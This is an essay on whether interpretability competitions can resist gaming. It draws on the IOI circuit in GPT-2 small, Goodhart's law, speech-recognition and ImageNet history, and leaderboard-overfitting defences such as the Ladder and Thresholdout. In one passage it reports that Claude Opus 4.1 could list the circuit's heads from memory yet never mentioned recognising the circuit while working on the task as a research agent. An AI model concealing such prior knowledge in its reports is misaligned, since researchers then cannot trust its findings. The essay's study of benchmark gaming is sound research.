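# Can competitions and leaderboards drive interpretability research without being gamed?

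## What interpretability researchers claim and what a scored competition needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this research with behavioural evaluation, which records a network's output for each input without examining its internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), defines understanding a network's mechanisms as being able to use knowledge of them to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

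Speech recognition and computer vision made much of their progress through shared tasks, in which many teams work on one problem with the same data, rules and scoring, and a public leaderboard ranks their entries. Interpretability researchers have begun to use shared tasks too. How much these tasks help will depend on what the researchers claim to have found, because a competition can only score a claim that somebody knows how to check.

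### One sentence in one small model

An English speaker would continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and even quite small language models usually do the same. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this problem as the indirect-object task, using a drink instead of an apple. The version with the apple comes from *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which scores interpretability methods against one another.

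Wang and colleagues worked on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million weights. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input sentence. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights for a particular sentence. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. The comparison conveys the difficulty fairly well, because an outsider has the machine code and can inspect the memory at any moment, but has no variable names or comments.

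The text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The network then assigns every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this pattern, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56 logits, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

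Where does the gap come from? Wang and colleagues attribute most of it to 26 of the 144 attention heads. A subset of this sort, together with the connections between its members, is a circuit. Its main route has three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads register that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pick up that information and use it to steer the next group of heads away from John.
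3. Name-mover heads draw on the name that remains and copy it to the output.

The proposed algorithm lists the names, removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. The other heads in the circuit fit this description less neatly. Some detect the repetition by a second route, some make the correct answer less likely, and some do little until other heads fail.

The evidence for all this comes from interventions, in which a researcher replaces part of the network's internal activity and watches the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on the sentence about Mary and John but replaces one head's output with the same head's output on another sentence, here one with three unrelated names, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrinks, the head was contributing something specific to those names. A knockout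 instead replaces the head's output with an average over many such sentences, which preserves the information that there is a name but not which one. Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual level of activity, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way.

The activity at any point in the network is a long list of numbers, and a feature is a direction or pattern in that list which represents one concept, such as the position of a repeated name. Olah concedes that a satisfying definition is "surprisingly hard". Defining features as properties that people can name excludes anything the network represents that people have no word for. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures like "car and cat". Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns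 to represent the activity using only a few features at a time from a large set. The method yields thousands of features, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or play no causal role.

### Three kinds of claim

The account of GPT-2 small contains claims of three kinds, which call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that these components matter. To test it, Wang and colleagues knocked out every attention head outside the circuit and found that what remained kept 87% of the original gap. Researchers call this closeness between circuit and full network faithfulness. But when the team knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A head can therefore contribute in the intact network and still look dispensable when removed. Faithfulness alone also could not establish which heads belonged in the circuit,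 since a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer, matched the full network about as closely as the larger one did.

The analyst's choices also seem to affect the conclusions a great deal. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares thousands of defensible ways of running a circuit analysis on one model and one task. Pairs of analyses reached different conclusions 73% of the time. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is located in the network's early layers, and the second most common was that it is in the late layers.

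A second kind of claim is that particular activity in the network represents a particular quantity. In the example, the quantity is the position of the first "John", and the claim is that the heads which detect repetition pass it on. Researchers often test such claims with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the quantity from the activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) separates four properties that people wrongly treat as equivalent: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". It proposes a control tied to the identity of the variable, since an intervention can disturb the output for reasons unrelated to the quantity.

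Wang and colleagues had in effect run such a control. When they replaced the output of the repetition-detecting heads with output from sentences in which the position information differed, the gap fell at least 88% as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as far. So these heads pass on John's position in the sentence and almost nothing about his name. That is much better evidence than a probe could give, but it falls short of the highest of the six levels into which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims about features. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the quantity better with access to the activity than without it, and at the highest, the explanation correctly predicts the results of changes that were not used to construct it.

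The third and most ambitious kind of claim is that the network runs this algorithm. This claim covers sentences nobody has tried yet, so it is both useful and open to refutation. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence so that Mary's name, too, occurred twice before the blank. Read literally, the three-step algorithm would then strike out both names and leave none to output. The network's rate of scoring "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23%, whereas with an extra mention of John it was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the network relies on detecting repetition. But it still favoured "Mary" in about three quarters of the sentences where the algorithm had no answer, so something else also affects its output. A harsher test gave further evidence that the explanation was incomplete. The team searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently,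 and found some for which the two diverged by as much as 3.09 logits, most of the original gap.

There may not be a single right algorithm to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several different algorithms passed the standard causal tests. Whether large language models are equally ambiguous is an open question. If they are, asking competitors which algorithm a network runs would be a poor test, because more than one answer would be correct.

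Authors easily slip from one of these kinds of claim to another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the experiments behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, an intervention establishes "a circuit" but the paper claims "the circuit", which requires ruling out the alternatives. They blame immature terminology more than unreliable findings, which seems fair. In a competition, though, the winner depends on the wording, because a score that measures whether components matter cannot show which team found the algorithm.

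### The five parts of a competition

*Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) lists what machine-learning contests have in common: public training data, a shared task, and a referee that automatically scores each entry on data the competitors cannot see. For interpretability, it helps to divide the referee's job and add the reward, which gives five parts.

A scored competition depends on a task with an answer key, the known correct answers (or ground truth) against which the referee compares entries. Scoring fails when the key is wrong, incomplete or only one of several correct answers. Even keys based on published work can be unreliable. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, rechecked an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" in another small model, Pythia-160M. Over 150 ordinary passages,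 the head gave its highest attention to the previous token only 42% of the time. With that label in the answer key, a careful entrant who declined to repeat it would have lost marks.

The scoring rule turns the comparison into a number. It fails when an entry can score well without the property the organisers care about, as the smaller circuit did on faithfulness.

Hidden data, usually a private test set, stops contestants from tailoring entries to the questions, unless the answers leak. In interpretability, they can leak through the scientific literature, because language models train on it and contestants now use language models to do the research. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, about the indirect-object circuit, and it listed attention heads by layer and number, along with their roles, without running any experiments. The same model had never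 mentioned recognising the circuit while working on the task as a research agent.

A scored competition also needs evaluation software to run the entries and take the measurements. This software fails when an entry can tamper with the measuring. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) told entrants to its 2026 contest on estimating a network's average output that its tool for counting their arithmetic operations was "definitely hackable". Finally, the competition needs a ranking or prize to give people a reason to take part, and this fails when the easiest way to win teaches nobody anything.

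### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Gaming here means raising a score without the improvement that the organisers want the score to show, regardless of intent. It covers both a contestant who edits a counter in the computer's memory and one who follows every rule and optimises a faulty score in good faith. In both cases, the leaderboard misleads someone who reads it to learn which method is best.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* gives the better-known version, which Strathern wrote in 1997 about examinations, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

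Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs nothing more than an imperfect score. Write the score as M = G + ε, where G is the true quality of an entry and ε is random error that averages zero. The entry with the highest M probably has a high G, but it probably also had a lucky ε. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, with variances σ²_G and σ²_ε, then an entry that scores d points above the average is better than average, in expectation, by

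d × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ε).

If quality and measurement error have equal variances, a ten-point lead on the leaderboard corresponds to an expected five-point lead in quality. This gap arises even when nobody cheats. A more precise score reduces it, but no imperfect score eliminates it.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes entries outside the familiar range, where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone changes the score, or something that feeds into it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher changes grades without improving anyone's education. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own aims, and a cash prize gives them a fairly direct reason to enter.

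Interpretability already has an example of innocent gaming. Joshi and colleagues describe, under the heading "proxy gaming", how a sparse autoencoder can score well without finding the concepts that the network uses. It can reconstruct the network's activity accurately from a few active features, and short descriptions can predict well when those features are active. Many different sets of features score about equally well on the training objective, so a good score does not identify the right set.

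Organisers can disqualify an entrant who tampers with the software, but they need a better score to deal with entrants who honestly optimise a flawed one. Designing a better score requires knowing what a right answer looks like. In the Mary and John example, organisers can measure how the output changes when they switch off an attention head, but nobody has an independent record of the algorithm that GPT-2 small learned. For which interpretability claims do all five parts of a competition work?

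## How shared tasks advanced speech recognition and computer vision

Speech recognition had a poor reputation in the 1980s, and its researchers adopted all five parts of a competition mainly to win back their funders' trust. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of searching large collections of documents, had run shared tasks since the 1960s, but speech recognition became the model that other fields copied.

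### Pierce's letter and the return of funding

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. Funders listened to Pierce, who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM researcher who did most to answer the letter, quotes its harshest passages. Pierce compared people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and wrote that their work had been "an experience, not an experiment". He said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything the next team could use.

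Pierce also objected on scientific grounds, concluding that general speech recognition would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Furui (2015), *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, recounts his example of a noisy train. Native speakers can follow a conversation there that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they guess much of what they hear.

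Liberman credits the letter with halting most American work on the problem. Companies and universities left the field or kept to small tasks, such as recognising single words when one known person read them from a short list. Bell Laboratories itself stopped, and according to Furui it resumed only some years later, when the researcher Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce was probably not the only cause. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) also lists the frustration of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, with the speech projects it funded between 1971 and 1975.

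Jelinek's group at IBM kept working on general dictation from 1972. It treated the speaker's words as a message and the sound as a distorted copy of it. Given a recording A, the computer looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

P(W) × P(A | W),

where the first term is the probability that someone would say those words and the second is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The group estimated both from data. It could therefore change one part of the system, run the new version on the same test recordings and count whether the errors went down. In Liberman's view, this turned Pierce's "experience" into an experiment.

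Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, extended the idea from rival algorithms to rival laboratories. Every site received the same training material and was scored by the same automatic measure, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared the hidden test data and acted as referee. Wayne seems to have aimed first to reassure sceptics. Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, that no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time.

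Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman reports that they changed their minds because the arrangement had unplanned advantages. Newcomers could start with a well-defined problem and the data to work on it. Groups that shared a task also came to share assumptions and could learn from each other's results. DARPA could show its funders a falling error rate every year, even when there was no product to sell. American government research projects typically run for about five years, but Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, count nearly three decades of continuous funding for this field.

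The organisers also kept making the task harder. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a NIST chart covering 1988 to 2003, begins with people reading sentences aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tasks used vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, then spontaneous speech, news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

### Word error rate

The score on that chart is the word error rate. A recogniser may leave words out or add extra ones, so a program cannot simply compare its fifth word with the fifth word of the correct transcript. It first lines up the two texts in whichever way needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference transcript (N):

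word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose the speaker said "please call the bank before noon on Friday" and the recogniser wrote "please do call a bank before noon Friday". It inserted "do", substituted "a" for "the" and deleted "on". Dividing these three errors by the eight words in the reference gives a word error rate of 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.

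Word error rate gives every word the same weight. Dropping "not" from "do not pay the invoice" counts as one error, the same as dropping "the", although only the first mistake reverses the instruction. Even so, a transcript with fewer wrong words is usually more useful, and any laboratory can calculate the rate quickly and get the same answer as its rivals.

### The ImageNet challenge

The most influential shared task in computer vision, the annual ImageNet challenge, began in 2010. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford had introduced ImageNet a year earlier as a very large collection of photographs arranged by the nouns in a dictionary database. The challenge used 1,000 of its categories, such as minibus and great white shark, with about 1.2 million labelled images for training. Contestants' systems then labelled roughly 100,000 test images for which the organisers kept the correct labels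 secret.

In the main classification contest, an entry could offer five labels for each image, and the referee counted it as correct if any of the five matched the answer key. The share of images on which all five missed is the top-5 error. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph of a dog on a sofa may carry either label in the key. The winning error fell every year:

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
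|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, beat the 2012 runner-up by nearly ten percentage points. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. A version of AlexNet also trained on additional ImageNet pictures reached 15.3%. Earlier contestants had mostly written their own procedures for describing edges and textures, then trained a classifier on the descriptions. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from the pixels and applies each of them across the whole image. Codesota's *The Benchmark that Changed Everything* describes its victory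 as the definitive shift from hand-made features to learned ones.

Neural networks had been around for decades, but many vision researchers doubted that they would work on large, varied photographs. A ten-point lead on a hidden test that the sceptics had entered themselves was much harder to dismiss than a paper by the same three people on their own data would have been. By 2013, most of the leading entries used convolutional networks.

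### Why the method worked in these fields

Four conditions seem to account for much of this success. People broadly agreed on the right answers, a program could score entries with little effort, the score was fairly close to what users wanted, and competitors could copy each other's methods. Neither field fully met all four.

Careful listeners transcribe a clearly read sentence in nearly the same words, but they agree less about casual speech. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, note that several companies had reported error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, within the range at which human transcribers disagree. Once error rates are that low, a further improvement may only mean that a system has learned one transcriber's habits. ImageNet had a similar problem. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that about 20% of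 its images have more than one valid label. That project needed a 400-page guide and help from a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience to label 40,000 images consistently.

Disagreement between human judges was a bigger problem in part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Church and Hestness report that human judges agree with each other about as often as computer systems agree with the judges. The systems still make mistakes that no person would make, but the automatic score does not distinguish these from reasonable differences of opinion. They think this has held back progress for decades. Organisers could send disputed answers to human judges after the systems have run, as document-search contests do, but they would have to pay for judging with every new entry.

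Why did ImageNet survive a faulty answer key when tagging did not? Part of the answer may be that a contest needs only to put the entries in the right order. Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book-length study of why such tests work, concludes that rankings are their main scientific product, and that the accuracy figures are secondary. A simple case shows how a ranking can survive errors in the key. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that a random fraction e of the key is wrong. An entry whose true accuracy is a will then have a measured accuracy of

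a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With e = 10%, entries that are truly 90% and 85% accurate score 82% and 78%. Both scores are too low, but the better entry still leads, by four points instead of five. The number of test items needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the organisers need about 50% more test items. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of work by Hardt's group, says that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank entries is to collect only one label per item and spend more of the budget on additional items.

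This holds only if the errors in the answer key are unrelated to the entries. If the people who wrote the key share a bias with one contestant, that contestant gains on every question the bias affects, and a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Cheap scoring mattered because progress came from a great many trials. Transcribing speech or labelling photographs is expensive, but the organisers pay for it once, and every later comparison needs little more than computer time. Vision researchers saved more by trying out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and moving the promising ones to ImageNet. Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that more than 15,000 papers include CIFAR-10 results. The rankings of popular models on the two datasets largely agree, so CIFAR-10 results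 were a good guide to ImageNet results.

In both fields, shared tasks look weakest in how closely they match the intended use. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's Gap", named after a colleague who saw systems do much better in academic contests than on sponsors' actual problems. Church and Kordoni ask why, if computers transcribe speech better than people, captions on video services contain so many errors. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a company blog post by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, makes the same complaint about newer voice tests and adds that models can learn patterns peculiar to a public test. A prize does not guarantee usefulness either. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for the best predictions of its customers' film ratings but never put the full winning system to use.

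The ImageNet contest was useful because methods that won it also worked elsewhere, even though few people need software to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of ImageNet's size that was otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the important ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs finished in exactly the same order. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but improvements on the old test carried over to the new one. However, in a comparison on six practical datasets, including camera-trap and satellite images, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results on several of them.

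The fourth condition, copying, most directly addresses Pierce's complaint that researchers never built on each other's work. In 1989, IBM gave away its parallel English and French text of Canadian parliamentary debates, so translation researchers elsewhere could work on the same problem. Krizhevsky released the code behind AlexNet. If the Toronto team had kept its method secret, other researchers would have learned from the 2012 result that a ten-point gain was possible, but not how to achieve it.

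Church and Kordoni cite IBM's Watson as a famous win that taught the field less than it could have. People remember that Watson beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but not how it did so. Church and Kordoni prefer the approach of TREC, a long-running series of text-search evaluations whose participants agree in writing not to advertise their results. The organisers of one TREC contest grouped the entries by type and found that systems using large language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods, a finding readers can use without knowing who won.

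### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that shared tasks reward tiny improvements in a score and discourage people from asking why anything works. Church, who had helped bring measurement back into language research, warned in 2017 that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard". According to Church and Hestness, few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. They say reviewers now grade papers more on numbers than on insight.

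Liberman's history contains a good reply to the first half of the complaint. A very large number of small improvements over several decades produced usable speech recognition and machine translation without any major breakthrough. The 2012 ImageNet result is also evidence that a leaderboard can reveal a large advance. On insight, Liberman hopes that the engineering will help science in return, and compares the resulting tools to the microscope and the telescope. That may be so, but the argument is about what scientists can do with a working recogniser. It is less reassuring for interpretability researchers, who are trying to produce the explanation itself.

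A second objection is that a popular task narrows the field around it. Church and Kordoni remember when linguists, philosophers, psychologists and dictionary-makers attended language conferences, and believe many of them no longer feel welcome. They cite an analysis in which a dozen institutions, including Stanford, Microsoft and Google, accounted for half of dataset use. They also quote a three-line conference review that rejected a paper mainly because its results did not beat the best existing models.

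Church and Hestness defend the older contests by arguing that Wayne chose tasks to serve long-term goals and deliberately brought separate disciplines together. They blame the present narrowness on weak leadership and careless reviewing. This is persuasive about Wayne, but it makes the method's success depend on having someone like him in charge. It also leaves out how bad reviewing was before the contests. Church and Hestness recall reviewers who gave high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to the rest. A score at least gave outsiders a way past those reviewers.

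Hardt grants nearly all of the objections, including the charge that contests encourage gaming, and asks why the method succeeded anyway. Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes in the essay. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's term "iron rule" for the bargain that made this success possible, in which researchers may use any method but must justify it by beating the best previous score. In his book, he credits the research community's habits, such as sharing code and expecting new work to beat the previous best, more than its statistics.

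Those habits developed when models performed one task and learned from a known training set. Language models learn from vast collections of web text, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. When a test combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few poor models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones. The stable rankings of the ImageNet years are therefore weak evidence that a leaderboard started today will rank its entries correctly.

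## How leaderboards mislead and what protects them

A leaderboard can mislead in at least four ways, and a defence against one often doesn't prevent the others. Contestants can use earlier scores on a test set to choose later entries, until the entries fit that test set better than they fit the problem, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting. They can also try many entries and report only the best, or submit an entry that tampers with the evaluation software. Even when everyone behaves well, the score can measure something other than what the organisers want.

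| Failure | Main defence | Would new hidden data expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Reveal less about the test set, and rank final entries on unused items | Yes |
| Selective reporting | Publish every result, or score the chosen entry again | Yes, if the referee scores only the chosen entry on it |
| Exploiting the software | Keep the entry away from the scoring program | Often not |
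| Score differs from goal | Check the score against an independent measure of the goal | No, if it comes from the same source |

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

In a hypothetical contest with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, only the organisers know the answers, but the leaderboard shows the percentage correct after each submission. A contestant who has never looked at the questions submits 100 lists of random answers. The scores cluster around 50%, typically a point or two away. A list that scores 52% has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and so does a list that scores 48% once the contestant reverses every answer in it. The contestant reverses all the lists that scored below 50%, then submits the majority answer to each question across the 100 lists.

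This combined list will get about 60% of the questions right. With 1,000 random lists instead of 100, it will get about 79%. On fresh questions it will get 50%, since the contestant has learned nothing about the subject. After the reversals, each list beats chance by an average of 1.3 points, and the vote adds up these small advantages while the random errors partly cancel. For k random lists and n questions, the expected score is roughly

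Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse a slightly weaker version of the attack, which discards the losing lists instead of reversing them and reaches about 57% and 71%. They prove that the error it causes on an ordinary leaderboard grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the attack tolerates rounding errors of up to about 1/√n, so rounding that fine would hinder it only on a test set of more than ten billion items.

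A contestant can run a milder form of the attack without meaning to, by trying many small changes, keeping those that raise the public score and combining them.

Kaggle's main protection is to split the hidden items at random into two parts. The public leaderboard uses one part during the contest, and the other decides the winner at the end. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends ranking contestants only on examples for which the referee has never reported a score. This protects the prize, but it does not make the public leaderboard accurate during the contest, and it is of little help to a benchmark with no closing date.

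### Revealing less about the hidden data

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, gives a team a new score only when its entry beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, η. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old best. The Ladder also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of η. If the margin is one point and the team's best is 70%, an entry that gets 70.6% still shows as 70%, and one that gets 71.4% shows as 71%. Most of the attacker's random lists would therefore give the attacker no information.

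The proof works by counting what a contestant could possibly learn. The posted score can improve only about 1/η times, so a short message could describe the whole history of replies by listing when the improvements came and how large they were. A limited number of possible histories means a limited number of entries that the contestant could build from them. A reasonably large test set can score all of those entries accurately at once. With a suitable margin, the error in the posted best score is, with high probability, at most of the order of

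(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), so the Ladder may have room for improvement. It is already much better than an ordinary leaderboard. With 1,000 test items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 14%.

The guarantee is still weak for small contests. With 1,000 submissions and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the full formula requires more than 40,000 test items. The Ladder did much better in simulation. When Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's score stayed within the range that chance would produce, while the ordinary score drifted steadily away from the truth. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder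 that sets its own margin by a statistical test. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. Honest contestants would apparently lose little except the ability to see small improvements in their score.

The simplest form of the Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a contestant has M accounts, the number of test items needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³. A contestant with ten accounts therefore forces the organisers to collect about ten times as much test data.

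Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, deal with a related problem. A researcher has training data and a holdout, which is data set aside for testing, and wants to check many ideas against the holdout without wearing it out. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each idea in this way:

1. It measures the result on both the training data and the holdout.
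2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training result. The researcher could have calculated that alone.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and takes one unit from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The researcher therefore learns about the hidden data mainly when an idea fails to carry over to it. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about people without revealing any one person's record. If no single test item noticeably affects the replies, the researcher cannot tailor a model to particular items.

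Suppose the researcher asks m questions, wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, and accepts a probability β that some answer is not. As long as fewer than B of the ideas overfit, the holdout needs at most the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

items. The first factor is about what the researcher would need if all m questions were fixed in advance. The freedom to choose each question after seeing the last answer multiplies this by something close to √B. The number of questions can thus grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that most of the ideas are sound.

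To show the danger of reusing a holdout set in the ordinary way, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated researcher picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by up to four points. When the team made 20 of the attributes mildly informative, the simulated researcher still found a good classifier, so the method did not hide these real effects.

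A competition that adopted Thresholdout would have to run each entry on both sets of data, so contestants would need to submit working models instead of lists of answers.

### Why real contests overfit less

These theorems describe the worst that a contestant could do. Evidence about what contestants actually do is much more reassuring.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped by 11% to 14% on their new ImageNet images because those images were slightly harder, not because of a decade of adaptive overfitting. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point of the drop. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have gained little on the new images, because researchers had tuned them against the old ones for longest. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures, it went with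 1.7. Counting only each model's first guess, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model of 2018 fell by less, from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to the way the replication matched old and new images for quality. It matched them by how often human annotators agreed that an image fitted its label. With a limited number of annotators, these estimates were noisy, so some new images passed because their agreement rate was overestimated, and they were harder than the estimates suggested. After correcting for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5. This bias is another example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it arose in the quality control of a study that was looking for overfitting.

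Kaggle avoids the problem by dividing hidden items at random, so neither half is harder except by chance. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. The busiest contest they examined in detail received 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 test items in each half. Scores on the two halves agreed closely, even among the top tenth of entries. Across the contests, any overfitting usually affected accuracy by less than one percentage point.

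Five of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy were exceptions, with noticeably higher public scores than private ones. In one, the organisers had not divided the data at random. Another had a public test set of 90 items, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and the last had some 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test items. Finer statistical tests also showed gaps larger than chance would explain in several of the big contests, especially among the leading entries, so some overfitting probably occurred, though too little to matter much.

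One possible reason contestants do so little damage is that they adopt a change only when it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt suggest that a researcher who does this is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Contestants also want to win on the private data, so they have no reason to use their submissions on random answers.

Interpretability contests may be less safe than Kaggle's because their test sets can be far smaller. Each test item may be a whole network, or a circuit that took researchers months to work out, so organisers may have dozens of items rather than thousands. With 90 yes-or-no items, the majority-vote attack would reach about 80% after 100 submissions.

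### Reporting only the best result

In June 2015 the ImageNet organisers announced that a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit to the ImageNet test server at least 200 times in under six months. The rules allowed two submissions a week. The organisers asked the team not to submit for a year, and Baidu apologised. The team had reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, just ahead of Google's 4.82%.

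Extra submissions allow adaptive overfitting, and they also help a team that learns nothing from its scores and simply reports the best one. On 100,000 images, chance typically moves an error rate of this size by about 0.07 points. If 200 equally good entries made unrelated mistakes, the luckiest would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is three-quarters of Baidu's lead. Entries from one team share many of their mistakes, so the real advantage was probably smaller, but nobody reading the leaderboard could tell how large it was.

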